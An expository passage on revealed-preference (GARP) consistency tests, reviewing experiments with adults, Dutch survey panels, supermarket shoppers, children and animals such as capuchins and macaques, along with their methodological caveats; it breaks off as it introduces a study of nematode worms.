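Early experiments on adults gave very different failure rates. Raymond Battalio and co-authors (1973) studied women in a psychiatric hospital who bought goods at its shop while the experimenters made large changes to the prices. Between 5% and 50% of the women violated revealed preference, depending on how one allows for recording errors. Varian later scored these patients' records. In an experiment by Reinhard Sippel (1997), 24 of 42 students violated GARP. James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) found violations among only 9% of 142 students.

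Harbaugh and colleagues, who review all three experiments, point out that some tests are harder to pass than others. Sippel's students faced ten budgets, each covering eight goods, and could buy almost any quantity of each. Andreoni and Miller's students faced eight budgets and divided money between themselves and one other person. Ten budgets give 45 pairs of choices that could conflict, compared with 28 for eight budgets, and with eight goods the choices can also form longer cycles.

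The range for the hospital patients is wide because the test is pass-or-fail, so a small error can change the result. If the bundle a patient turned down would have cost 99% of what she spent, one packet of cigarettes recorded wrongly can create or hide a violation. The patients' tastes may also have changed from week to week. Sippel, and Andreoni and Miller, avoided that problem by presenting all the budgets together and carrying out only one of the choices, picked at random.

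A low failure rate can also mean that the test rarely detects inconsistent choices. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) simulated 25,000 random choosers for each of three test lengths. The simulated choosers divided money between two accounts, with a new budget line drawn at random for each choice.

| Choices per random chooser | No violations | CCEI above 0.95 | CCEI above 0.90 |
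|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that most earlier experiments asked for too few choices to rule out random behaviour. But tests of similar length can differ widely in how often random choosers score highly. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave supermarket customers the same 22 budgets. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9 on those budgets, compared with 28.9% in the table for a test of similar length. This difference suggests that researchers need to simulate random choice on their own budgets instead of using a figure from another study.

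### Fifty portfolios each

The 2007 experiment by Choi and colleagues became the model for much of the later work. In it, 93 undergraduates and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 decisions on a computer, dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Kurtz-David and colleagues later used this format for brain scans. The accounts were equally likely to pay out for 47 participants, and one was twice as likely as the other for the remaining 46. The experimenters paid 50 cents a token for one randomly drawn round, and a session lasted about an hour and a half.

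Sixty of the 93 participants had a CCEI above 0.95, and nine scored below 0.80. The mean was 0.954 according to a later paper by two of the same economists, and 0.937 according to Chen and colleagues. The 25,000 random choosers averaged 0.60 and none reached 0.95, so luck cannot explain the participants' scores above 0.95. Choi and colleagues scored slightly leniently, treating two portfolios as identical if they were within one token of each other, to allow for imprecise clicking.

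Simple rules can also guarantee a perfect score but, at least in their exact form, they account for few of these participants' high scores. One person always put nearly the same number of tokens in each account. Another, with a few exceptions, spent nearly the same amount on each. Three kept a minimum of ten tokens in each account and put the rest in the cheaper one. Nobody in the group with equally likely accounts always put everything in the cheaper account. Most participants' choices were less regular, and Choi and colleagues could not sort them into types.

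Many participants adjusted smoothly as prices changed. Others switched abruptly. One put all the tokens in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, but divided them almost equally when the prices were close. Behaviour like this can still fit a single utility function, though it would be an unusual one.

Participants can score highly in this kind of task without knowing all the odds. In the three-asset experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, participants knew the probability of only one of the three outcomes. The distribution of their CCEI scores was very similar to that in an otherwise identical experiment where participants knew all three probabilities.

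### A national panel

People at one university may be unusually good at such tasks. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave a 25-round version to 1,182 adults in the CentERpanel, an internet survey panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Participants used the same interface at home, and each point was worth €0.25.

Their mean CCEI was 0.881, well below the 0.954 at Berkeley. The true gap is probably wider, because a test with 25 budgets is easier to pass than one with 50. Scores also differed between social groups. The table gives estimates from a regression that controls for the other characteristics, occupation and number of children.

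| Group | Comparison group | Difference in mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–64 | Under 35 | −0.052 |
| Aged 65 and over | Under 35 | −0.051 |
| Vocational college or university | Lowest education level | +0.026 |
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month | Under €2,500 a month | +0.033 |
| Women | Men | −0.024 |
| Living with a partner | No partner | −0.026 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but together the characteristics explain only about 7% of the variation in scores. Age, schooling and income are therefore weak predictors of how consistently a person will choose.

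Dropouts may also have biased the comparison by age. Another 190 people logged in but gave up, and 46% of them were 65 or older, compared with 20% of those who finished. If these dropouts would have scored badly, the survey understates the decline with age. Choi and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for this selection and got almost identical estimates. The correction relies on the assumption that how often people had answered the panel's earlier questionnaires affected whether they took part but was otherwise unrelated to their consistency.

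Only 29 people almost always put every point in the same account, which gives a perfect CCEI even when the other account is cheaper. To detect milder forms of this habit, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirrored set, made by swapping the two accounts and their prices. A consistent person who treats the two equally likely accounts alike should remain consistent when the mirrored choices are added. The mean CCEI for the combined choices was 0.733, so many people whose own choices were fairly consistent had at times favoured the more expensive account.

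### Consistency and household wealth

The Dutch study's most influential result relates CCEI scores to household wealth. Choi and colleagues reasoned that wealth would be a demanding test of whether the CCEI measures a general ability to make decisions, because wealth depends on many decisions over a lifetime. They compared each household's net worth, excluding pensions, with the score of the person who handled its finances.

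They had both figures for 703 households, whose wealth averaged about €164,000. The main regression used 517 of them, leaving out households with negative wealth, negative or missing income, or a financial decision-maker under 35, as well as a few extreme or incomplete cases. It controlled for current income, education, occupation, age, sex, having a partner and the number of children. With these controls, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, or 15% when younger households were included. The published version of *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014, *American Economic Review*) gives the range as 15–19%.

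To check whether consistent people had simply earned more over their lives, which a single year's income would not fully capture, Choi and colleagues added household income from two and four years earlier. The coefficient on the CCEI barely moved, from 1.93 to 1.89, in the 449 households with enough data. Leaving education out of the regression raised the coefficient only from 1.35 to 1.44. If unmeasured aspects of schooling explained the link, removing the measured ones would probably have had a larger effect.

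They also controlled for differences in preferences and beliefs, using participants' willingness to take risks in the experiment, their answers to survey questions about investment risk, a personality scale for conscientiousness, and their estimates of their chance of living to 80. None of these changed the coefficient much.

Housing may be part of the explanation. Households with a CCEI one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law treated homeowners with mortgages very generously. They also held somewhat less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, although the evidence for this was weak.

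The standard error in the main regression is large, so the effect could be anywhere from about 3% to about a third more wealth for each standard deviation in consistency. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because managing savings and investments may teach people to make consistent choices about risky portfolios. The added controls don't rule that out.

Intelligence is harder to control for than income. Only 467 of the participants had taken the panel's Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, and Choi and colleagues gave everyone else the average score. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and including the test reduced the coefficient on the CCEI somewhat. But a test with three questions and so many missing scores can remove only part of the influence of intelligence.

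The stricter score, computed from the choices combined with their mirror image, penalizes people who pay more for the same chance of a prize. That seems a clear mistake, yet the score did not help to predict wealth once the regression included the ordinary CCEI. Choi and colleagues suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. The result is still awkward for the view that the CCEI predicts wealth because it measures good decisions, since a person can get a perfect CCEI while making that mistake round after round.

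Echenique's warning about equal differences in the CCEI also applies to this regression, which associates a 0.05 rise in the index with the same percentage gain in wealth at every starting level. Choi and colleagues report similar conclusions with other indices, so the link between the CCEI and wealth is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of that index.

### Schooling and differences between countries

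The Dutch survey cannot show whether schooling makes people more consistent, because consistent people may also stay in school longer. A randomized experiment in Malawi gives better evidence. It offered randomly selected female secondary-school students a year of financial support for their education, which reduced absences and dropping out. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2018) report in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* that the students offered support had higher consistency scores than the others four years later. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for changes in cognitive and other skills.

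Students were selected for support at random, so the result can't be due to more consistent students seeking it out. The money may have improved the students' lives in other ways, and the study does not separate its effect from that of schooling. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that education and consistency are linked only because more consistent students stay in school longer.

*The Development Gap in Economic Rationality of Future Elites* (Alexander Cappelen and co-authors, 2023) compared students at elite universities in the United States and Africa. Most students in both groups came fairly close to maximizing a utility function, but the American students scored substantially higher. The two groups differed much more on a standard test of cognitive ability. Elite students are a small and unusual part of any population, so the study provides little evidence of how consistent the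 typical person is in either place.

### Donations

Economists who use records of real spending instead of experiments can't control prices, and they have to follow people for months, during which tastes may change. A charity appeal by the Bavarian State Opera avoided both problems. In *Testing consumer theory*, Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017) randomly assigned recipients to different offers. Every letter mentioned a wealthy donor who would add to the recipient's gift, but the terms varied. In one group the donor added 50 cents for each euro given, and in another a flat €20 to any gift.

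Both offers add €20 to a gift of €40. The 50% match adds more than the flat sum to larger gifts and less to smaller ones, so someone who would give more than €40 under the flat offer should also give more than €40 under the match. Because the letters were assigned at random, Adena and colleagues could compare the groups as if they were the same people facing different budgets.

Of the 18,725 recipients in the analysis, 780 donated. Thirteen of fourteen comparisons between groups fitted the theory. In the exception, one group's gifts were matched in full, while the other's were matched only above €50. The pattern of gifts over €50 should have been the same in both groups, but it differed, perhaps because the letter drew attention to that figure. Adena and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of donors behaved in line with GARP. Each person made only one choice, so nobody could contradict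 themselves. The estimate comes from comparing groups, which can hide individual inconsistencies that cancel out.

### Supermarket records

Supermarkets record long series of purchases by the same households. Echenique and colleagues used the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a city in the American Midwest from June 1991 to June 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. In all, 396 households (80%) violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small. The money pump index was typically about 6%, or about $12.80 for a household with average monthly food spending of $213. Violations were more severe in smaller households and, much as in the Dutch experiment, in less educated, poorer and older ones.

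Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that these households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations. This is weak support for rationality, because their test rejects too rarely. They also found no sign that comparisons between peak and off-peak periods produced worse violations, which seasonal changes in food preferences might cause.

Small violations are weaker evidence of rationality if the budgets leave little room for large ones. Suppose a household spends 10% more on food in June than in May, and no price changes by more than 5%. In June it can afford everything it bought in May, but in May it could not have afforded what it bought in June. Its choices in the two months therefore cannot conflict, whatever it buys. Supermarket prices often change too little, relative to household spending, for many of the budgets to cross.

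Dean and Martin studied household purchases in the paper that introduced the minimum cost index. Chen and colleagues report that the mean CCEI in that study was 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But after comparing the households with random choices on the same budgets, Dean and Martin concluded that the households were only moderately more rational than chance.

The permutation test by Cherchye and co-authors, which compares people's choices with reshuffled versions of them, supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues report that 82% of participants in a money-sharing experiment passed at the 5% level, compared with 30% of people making real-life choices.

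To get enough data, researchers in most scanner studies add up spending over a month and combine hundreds of products into a few categories such as meat or drinks. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, argue that this requires strong assumptions about preferences, which make it hard to tell bad decisions from side effects of the grouping. They instead use daily records of the individual products, identified by barcode, that 1,664 Danish households bought in 2015. They estimate that the average household wasted about half of its day-to-day consumption budget through inconsistent choices.

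That is far more than the earlier figures suggest, and the method has to fill in about 98% of the prices. The average household bought about 490 different products over the year but only about eight on a typical shopping trip, and the data contain no price for a product when the household did not buy it. Daily data also make ordinary stocking up look like a change of taste. Someone who buys coffee on Monday will probably not want more on Tuesday, whatever it costs.

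Crawford and Pless reply that such artefacts should be unrelated to people's state of mind. In their data, people who reported feeling stressed or anxious made more consistent choices than others in similar material circumstances, possibly because worry made them pay more attention to prices. This is a reasonable argument that the measure reflects something about the shoppers. It would be less convincing if anxious people also shopped more often or stored less food, since either habit could change the score without improving their decisions. Even if the measure separates better shoppers from worse ones, it may still greatly overstate the average waste.

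### The same people in both settings

If consistent choice is a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also shop consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. They had purchase records for 6,144 people who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and recruited 1,055 of them for an experiment at nearby stores. In each of 22 rounds, participants chose one of 11 ways to divide tokens between two equally likely accounts.

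| Result for the same 1,055 people | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| No GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random choosers with a CCEI above 0.90 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Passed the permutation test at the 5% level | 77.1% | 22.7% |

The mean scores in the supermarket and the experiment are almost equal, but far fewer people score higher than their own reshuffled choices in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues conclude that people choose more randomly there than in the experiment. However, some households may always spend nearly the same share of their money on meat, and the permutation test cannot distinguish such steady habits from chance.

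Scores in the experiment and the supermarket were uncorrelated for the CCEI, the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index and the minimum cost index. People who passed the permutation test in the experiment were no more likely than others to pass it in the supermarket.

A weak correlation might only mean that one of the scores is unreliable. Chen and colleagues also had four years of records for 938 customers, and the CCEI from two of those years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with the CCEI from the other two. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, the correlation between scores for risky choices and for sharing money was 0.41. If 0.15 and 0.41 are rough measures of the reliability of the supermarket and experimental scores, a single ability that fully determined both would produce a correlation of only about 0.25, the square root of their product. The actual correlation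 was below 0.1, which is still evidence against a single ability, though noise could be hiding a modest common factor.

Scores from different experimental tasks correlate more strongly. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.31 between scores for risky choices and food choices, and 0.25 between scores for sharing money and food choices. Using the data from Malawi, Chen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.51 between scores for risky choices and choices about when to receive money.

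Interface habits may explain part of this agreement, because the risk and sharing tasks looked almost the same on screen. When prices were similar, some people tended to pick options near the middle in the risk task. Of these people, 45% did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20% of everyone else. Picking the middle is a consistent rule, so using it in both tasks would raise both scores without any skill at weighing options.

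The Chinese data make Choi and colleagues' interpretation of the Dutch finding about wealth less plausible, at least for food shopping. Choi and colleagues see the finding as evidence of a decision-making ability that applies across many kinds of choice. Consistency in a portfolio task could still reflect a narrower financial skill, which would help people decide how to invest or whether to buy a home but not how much meat to buy.

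In the Chinese experiment, unlike the Dutch one, education, income, age and sex had no clear relationship with the CCEI. However, the Chinese participants were all regular customers of one supermarket chain, so they were perhaps more alike than a national sample. In their supermarket purchases, people who shopped on ten more days a month had a CCEI about 0.024 higher, roughly the same as the gap between the most and least educated groups in the Netherlands.

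## Children choosing snacks and juice

If people learn to choose consistently through schooling, shopping or finding out what they like, young children should do much worse than adults on a revealed-preference test. Harbaugh and colleagues tested this in 2001. The question mattered to them because economists model family life as bargaining between people who each maximize a utility function, and because parents and governments use rewards and prohibitions to steer children. Children's responses are hard to predict if their choices reflect no stable preferences. In a survey of economic experiments with children, Sutter (2019) credits Harbaugh, Krause and their co-authors with pioneering the field in the late 1990s.

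### Eleven pages of crisps and juice

The participants were 31 second graders (about 7 years old) and 42 sixth graders (about 11) from public schools in Eugene, Oregon, and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21 on average). Whole school classes took part, so the children were a fair cross-section of the area, but the undergraduates were a more select group.

Each participant received a packet of 11 pages. Every page listed between three and seven bundles of crisps and juice, and the participant circled the one they liked best. Each list contained all the whole-number bundles on a budget line, but the children never saw prices or incomes and had no sums to do.

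Participants had to look at each page for 30 seconds before marking it. They then went through the packet again, with 15 seconds a page, and could change their choices. Finally, the experimenters picked one page, gave everyone a last chance to change their choice on it, and handed over the chosen bundle. On average, the second graders changed 2.0 choices, the sixth graders 1.2 and the undergraduates 0.75. Among second graders who began with the same number of violations, those who changed more choices ended with fewer violations, so the second look seems to have helped them. The results below are for the final choices.

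### Applying GARP to a short list

For a short list, Harbaugh and colleagues compare quantities instead of costs. One bundle is larger than another if it has at least as much of both goods and more of one. A child who circles bundle A reveals a preference for A over every other bundle on the page, and over any bundle smaller than one of those. The child violates GARP by revealing a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of choices, and also circling B on a page that offers a bundle larger than A. Choices that satisfy GARP fit a continuous, concave utility function that rises with every extra bag of snacks or box of juice.

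That last condition is stronger than the usual assumption that more is never worse. Consider a child who enjoys crisps and juice only together, one bag with one box, and doesn't care about leftovers. Writing bundles as (crisps, juice), this child likes (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 2) equally, because each makes two pairs. On a page with the whole-number bundles that cost 8 at prices (1, 2), no bundle makes more than two pairs, and the child might circle (2, 3). On the page for prices (2, 1), the child might circle (3, 2) for the same reason. The test records a contradiction even though these choices are consistent with the child's preferences, because the first page included (4, 2), which has more crisps than (3, 2), and the second included (2, 4), which has more juice than (2, 3).

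On a continuous budget line, the same child would have bought 8/3 of each good both times and passed the test. The adapted test has to count every extra box of juice as an improvement, which may not be true for a 7-year-old who already has enough.

### More consistent children, but not smaller errors

Harbaugh and colleagues counted one violation for each choice that conflicted with at least one other, so the highest possible count was 11. They also calculated the CCEI, treating each list as a continuous budget. For comparison, they simulated two sets of 10,000 random choosers. The first set picked each bundle on a page with equal probability. The second picked each bundle as often as the real participants had, which preserves the bundle's popularity but removes the connection between one person's choices.

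| Group | Average number of violations | Average CCEI | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random, equal probabilities | 8.9 | 0.65 | – |
| Random, participants' frequencies | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the second graders did far better than chance on both measures. The number of violations halved between the ages of 7 and 11, a statistically significant drop, and then barely changed. The CCEI hardly differed between the groups, with the undergraduates averaging only 0.01 higher than the second graders.

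The two measures disagree because they respond to different things. The percentages imply that 23 second graders, 16 sixth graders and 19 undergraduates violated GARP. Spread over those people alone, the violations come to about 5.8, 5.5 and 5.8 each. Older participants thus had a lower average because more of them made no violations, while those who did make violations made about as many as the 7-year-olds. (A count of five or six need not mean five or six mistakes, since one odd choice can conflict with several sensible ones.)

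By the same calculation, among those who violated GARP, the CCEI fell short of 1 by an average of roughly 0.09 for second graders, 0.11 for sixth graders and 0.17 for undergraduates. The inconsistent undergraduates therefore seem to have contradicted themselves by wider margins than the children did. Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that the undergraduates cared less about these snacks, although they were willing to queue for up to five minutes to collect them. Someone who doesn't much mind which bundle they get has little reason to avoid a large inconsistency.

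Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding from the percentages in the last column of the table that "only 26 percent of second graders can choose rationally", or that 11-year-olds are more than twice as likely as 7-year-olds to do so. People who passed this test might fail a harder one, and a harder test might also show improvement between ages 11 and 21. The results also depend on the task. Harbaugh and Krause (2000) gave children the money-sharing task in which only 9% of Andreoni and Miller's students had violated GARP, and found considerably more violations.

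### The economists who knew the test

Before turning to undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried graduate students and faculty in economics, hoping to set a standard for the children. All of them knew some revealed-preference theory. In interviews afterwards, they said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most picked corner bundles, which contain only one of the goods, because they knew this would guarantee a pass. The others committed some violations.

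Harbaugh and colleagues dropped the economists and recruited the undergraduates at the first meeting of a microeconomics course, before anyone had mentioned revealed preference. The economists' corner choices maximized their standing as economists more than their enjoyment of crisps and juice. A higher cut-off or a comparison with random choice would not have exposed this, since their choices were further from random than anyone's. The researchers found out by asking, and by noticing that so many people had chosen the same unlikely snack. A high score is evidence about someone's preferences over the goods only if they were not trying to score well.

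### Does reasoning ability explain it?

For 37 of the sixth graders, Harbaugh and colleagues had scores from a state mathematics test taken the year before. Pupils with better scores had slightly fewer violations. The estimated difference is about 0.7 fewer violations for a pupil scoring two standard deviations higher, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be anywhere from nearly three fewer to one more. The relation between test scores and the CCEI was also statistically insignificant. Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that 11-year-olds with below-average mathematical ability choose as rationally as adults with above-average intelligence. The data don't contradict this, but 37 pupils are a small sample for such a strong conclusion.

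Psychologists had long studied a related skill with puzzles such as "If Ted is older than Bill, and Bill is older than Jim, who is older, Ted or Jim?" A review by Leonard Breslow (1981) found that children seem to learn to solve these between ages 7 and 9. But a child who fails such puzzles could still avoid circular choices just by knowing what they like.

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) give evidence for this second explanation in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*. They asked children aged 5 to 11 to make a series of choices between two toys, two ways of sharing with someone else, or two lotteries. Three toys make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. Two of these patterns form a loop, so a child choosing at random would produce a loop in a quarter of trios on average.

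Many 5-year-olds produced loops. According to *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (2020), an account of the experiment for young readers, the loops mostly involved toys in the middle of a child's ranking. Even the youngest children knew which toys they liked most and least, but had trouble ordering the rest. By age 11, children produced almost no loops, like adults. A loop can matter even when no money changes hands. If a child prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, an adult can decide which fruit the child ends up with by choosing which two to offer first.

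The three kinds of choice developed differently. Children gradually became surer of both their favourite and least favourite toys, while they gradually learned which sharing options they liked most and which lotteries they liked least. Brocas and colleagues argue that improvements in transitive reasoning or attention cannot fully explain these differences. Such general skills would presumably have helped with all three kinds of choice in much the same way.

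### Pens, pencils and falling coins

A larger study in Naples, *Exploring Choice Errors in Children* (Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues, 2024), tested 676 primary-school pupils from four schools. Each pupil picked one pen from every possible selection of two or more from a set of four, 11 selections in all, and did the same with four pencils. Because the choices did not involve quantities, the test did not depend on the assumption that more is better. It could also detect menu effects, such as a child choosing the red pen over each of the others in pairs but picking the blue one when all four are on offer.

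The share of pupils whose choices fitted a ranking rose from 14% in the first grade to 47% in the fifth, when pupils are 10 or 11. The test is demanding. There are 20,736 ways to answer the 11 questions and only 24 of them fit a ranking of the four pens, so a random chooser would pass once in 864 attempts. That may be why fewer than half of these pupils passed, while 62% of the American sixth graders passed an easier test and children of the same age produced hardly any loops with pairs of toys.

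Caliari and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which a child has a fixed ranking of the items, notices each one only with some probability, and picks the best one they notice. In the school from the poorest area, the estimated probability of noticing a pencil rose from 0.67 in the first grade to 0.92 in the fifth. Under the model, a child there choosing between two pencils would take the less liked one about 25% of the time in the first grade and 7% in the fifth. In the most privileged school, the probability rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and by the fifth grade the gap between the two schools was no longer statistically significant.

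Children who reported stronger likes and dislikes also chose more consistently, which fits the finding about toys. This also suggests that some apparent errors were ties, because a child who likes two options equally may pick either. Scores on an abstract reasoning test predicted consistency on their own, but much less so once the analysis controlled for school year and parents' education.

Decisions about risk were harder. Pupils in the third to fifth grades chose between strips that marked five, six or seven of eight pockets as winning a prize, then watched a coin drop into one of the pockets, each equally likely. The share who chose seven rose only from 59% to 65%. In another version, they chose two of three strips to combine. The two strips with the most winning pockets overlapped and together covered only five, while the best pair covered seven. The share who chose the best pair rose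 from 32% to 56%.

Adult performance is not a reliable upper limit on such tasks. Only 20 of 54 women (average age 58) from an Italian craft group on Facebook picked the best strip in the easier version. A later version of *Exploring Choice Errors in Children* reports that loops and menu effects tended to occur together in choices without risk, as did the two kinds of error about risk, but that errors in choices with risk were broadly independent of errors in choices without it. Chen and colleagues found a similar separation between their customers' experimental and supermarket choices.

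### Older adults and a third good

The number of goods affects how consistently older adults choose. In *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) used a variant of GARP to compare the two age groups on bundles of two or three goods. With two goods, older adults did about as well as younger ones. With three, they committed more violations, and more serious ones. People with better working memory and higher IQ scores were more consistent, but only with three goods. The researchers conclude that age-related decline in working memory and in the ability to solve unfamiliar problems makes consistent choice harder.

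Adding a third good makes the test harder because people have more to keep in mind and longer cycles become possible. An earlier version of the study, *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, reports that older adults relied more on simple rules of thumb, which helped them stay consistent with only two goods. Their equal scores on the simple task therefore don't show that they compared the bundles as carefully as younger people did.

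Even when the task was only to divide points between two accounts, Dutch people over 50 scored lower than those under 35. Trouble using the computer is probably not the main reason. In *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages*, a study of more than 4,000 members of another Dutch panel, scores were significantly lower from age 63, and the relation with age remained after the researchers accounted for how well people could use the interface. They also found no evidence that differences between generations explained it.

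## Rats, monkeys and nematode worms

Animals can take a revealed-preference test without understanding money. The test requires two goods, a limited budget to spend on them, and a price for each good that the experimenter can change. Rats and pigeons have spent lever presses, capuchin monkeys have spent metal tokens, and nematode worms have spent the swallowing movements they make in a few minutes of feeding. The experimenter sets each price by choosing how much of the good one unit of the budget buys. If a token that used to buy one piece of apple now buys two, the price of apple has halved.

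### Rats and pigeons

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their co-workers began testing rats and pigeons in the 1970s. Each lever delivered a different food or drink, and the animal had a limited number of presses to divide between them. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975), they found that animals chose more of a good when a given amount took fewer presses to get, and less when it took more.

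A price rise also makes the animal poorer, which alone may change its diet. The animal can even buy more of the good whose price rose without being inconsistent, and Battalio, Kagel and Kogut reported such a case in 1991. Kagel, Battalio and Green therefore present experiments with income-compensated price changes in *Commodity-choice behavior I*, a chapter of their 1995 book. When the price of a good rises, the animal gets just enough extra presses to buy its old bundle. If it then switches to a bundle with more of that good, it violates GARP, because it chose the old bundle when it could have bought the new one for less than its whole budget. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that compensated demand curves slope downwards, as they should if animals avoid such violations.

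This test is much weaker than GARP applied to many budgets, because it compares two choices and checks only which way consumption moved. Suppose a rat has 12 presses, a unit of either drink takes one press, and the rat takes 6 units of each. The price of one drink then doubles, and the rat gets 18 presses, just enough to buy its old bundle. It can now buy at most 9 units of the drink whose price rose. If it picks a point on the new budget line at random, it buys less than 6 units of that drink, and so passes, two-thirds of the time. A rat that ignores prices and gives each lever half its presses buys 4.5 units and passes every time.

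Other evidence suggests that the animals were doing more than this. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, report that utility maximization explained the early rat and pigeon data much better than its rivals did. These included the matching law, a standard rule in psychology that animals divide their responses in proportion to the rewards each option yields. But in the 1975 experiments, the animals' behaviour was severely disrupted when the goods were essential and their relative prices changed a lot.

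### Capuchins with metal tokens

Chen and colleagues taught captive tufted capuchins to exchange aluminium discs for food. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of a small chamber, each showing a dish of food and holding out an empty hand. The monkey put a disc in one hand and received that experimenter's food. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade so that a habit of going left would not look like a preference for one food.

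Three monkeys first divided 12 tokens between apple and either grapes or gelatin cubes, at one piece a token. The experimenters then halved the price of apple, to two pieces a token, and cut the budget to nine or ten tokens, so the old bundle remained roughly affordable. All three monkeys ate more apple, as GARP requires. Two also raised the share of their tokens they spent on it, one from 47% to 69% and the other from 42% to 64%.

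The third monkey, AG, spent 51% of its tokens on apple before the change and 50% after it. AG's apple consumption rose from 6.1 pieces to 9.0 only because each token bought twice as much. With nine tokens, AG could have violated GARP only by spending three or fewer on apple. A monkey that always went to the same side would have spent about four and a half tokens on apple, because the experimenters kept swapping the sides on which the foods were offered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AG may have been paying no attention to prices.

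*Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* provides better evidence of attention. Seven capuchins initially showed no significant preference between two brands. After one brand became cheaper, six chose it in at least 94% of trades and the seventh chose it in 70%.

Chen and colleagues then tested for framing effects, changes in choice caused by how the same options are presented. Five capuchins traded with two experimenters for pieces of apple. The experimenters sometimes added or removed a piece before handing over the dish. Where the table gives two possible amounts, they were equally likely.

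| Experiment | Experimenter who showed 1 piece | Experimenter who showed 2 pieces | Trades with the one who showed 1 piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave 1 | Gave 1 or 2 | 13% |
| 2 | Gave 1 or 2 | Gave 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | Gave 1 | Gave 1 | 79% |

In experiments 2 and 3, the two experimenters gave the same amount of apple on average, yet the monkeys avoided the one who took pieces away. A GARP test on pieces of apple would not detect this avoidance, because an agent that cares only about apple is indifferent between the two experimenters and can choose either without contradicting itself. The monkeys were therefore responding to something that the usual description of the goods leaves out. Extra apple could outweigh this response, however. In experiment 1, they strongly preferred the experimenter who sometimes removed a piece, because trading with that experimenter brought them an extra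 half piece on average.

Chen and colleagues also see evidence of loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In experiment 2, a monkey could avoid a half chance of a loss and get a half chance of a gain by trading with the experimenter who showed one piece. In experiment 3 it could avoid a certain loss. If the attraction was stronger in experiment 3, then

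loss > ½ loss + ½ gain,

which means that a loss mattered more than a gain. The difference between 71% and 79% is statistically significant for the five monkeys together, but not for any one of them. All five also did experiment 3 after experiment 2, so extra practice in avoiding the experimenter who showed two pieces may have contributed. The evidence that the display mattered is much stronger than the evidence that losses outweighed gains.

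### Macaques choosing between juices

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had two rhesus macaques choose between two bundles at a time on a touch screen, rather than from a budget. Each bundle contained set amounts of two drinks. The experimenters kept one bundle fixed and varied the amount of one drink in the other until the monkey chose the two bundles equally often, which they took to mean that it liked them equally.

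The researchers found 921 of these points over several months, using 80 trials for each. Joined together, the points form indifference curves, which connect bundles the animal likes equally. The curves showed that one monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice. After drinking a lot of grape juice, it would give up much less.

The researchers then took bundles from different curves and checked whether the monkeys ranked them consistently. Across three series of tests, the share of trials that violated transitivity ranged from 0 to 13%. An adapted version of Afriat's index gave scores between 0.83 and 1. These scores are not directly comparable with a person's CCEI, because the researchers calculated them without budget lines, by shrinking pairs of test bundles until the violations stopped. Adding a third bundle to the screen did not change which bundle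 a monkey chose most often.

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues define a monkey as preferring bundle A to bundle B if it chooses A more often. They state that this departs from the classical theory, in which the agent chooses the best bundle every time. In an early test, an inexperienced monkey's indifference curves depended on which end the experimenters started from, but the researchers did not find this again in monkeys with several months' experience.

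### Worms between two streams of food

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic, bacteria-eating roundworm with 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave it a GARP test in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. The team included the economists William Harbaugh and James Andreoni, who had earlier tested children and students.

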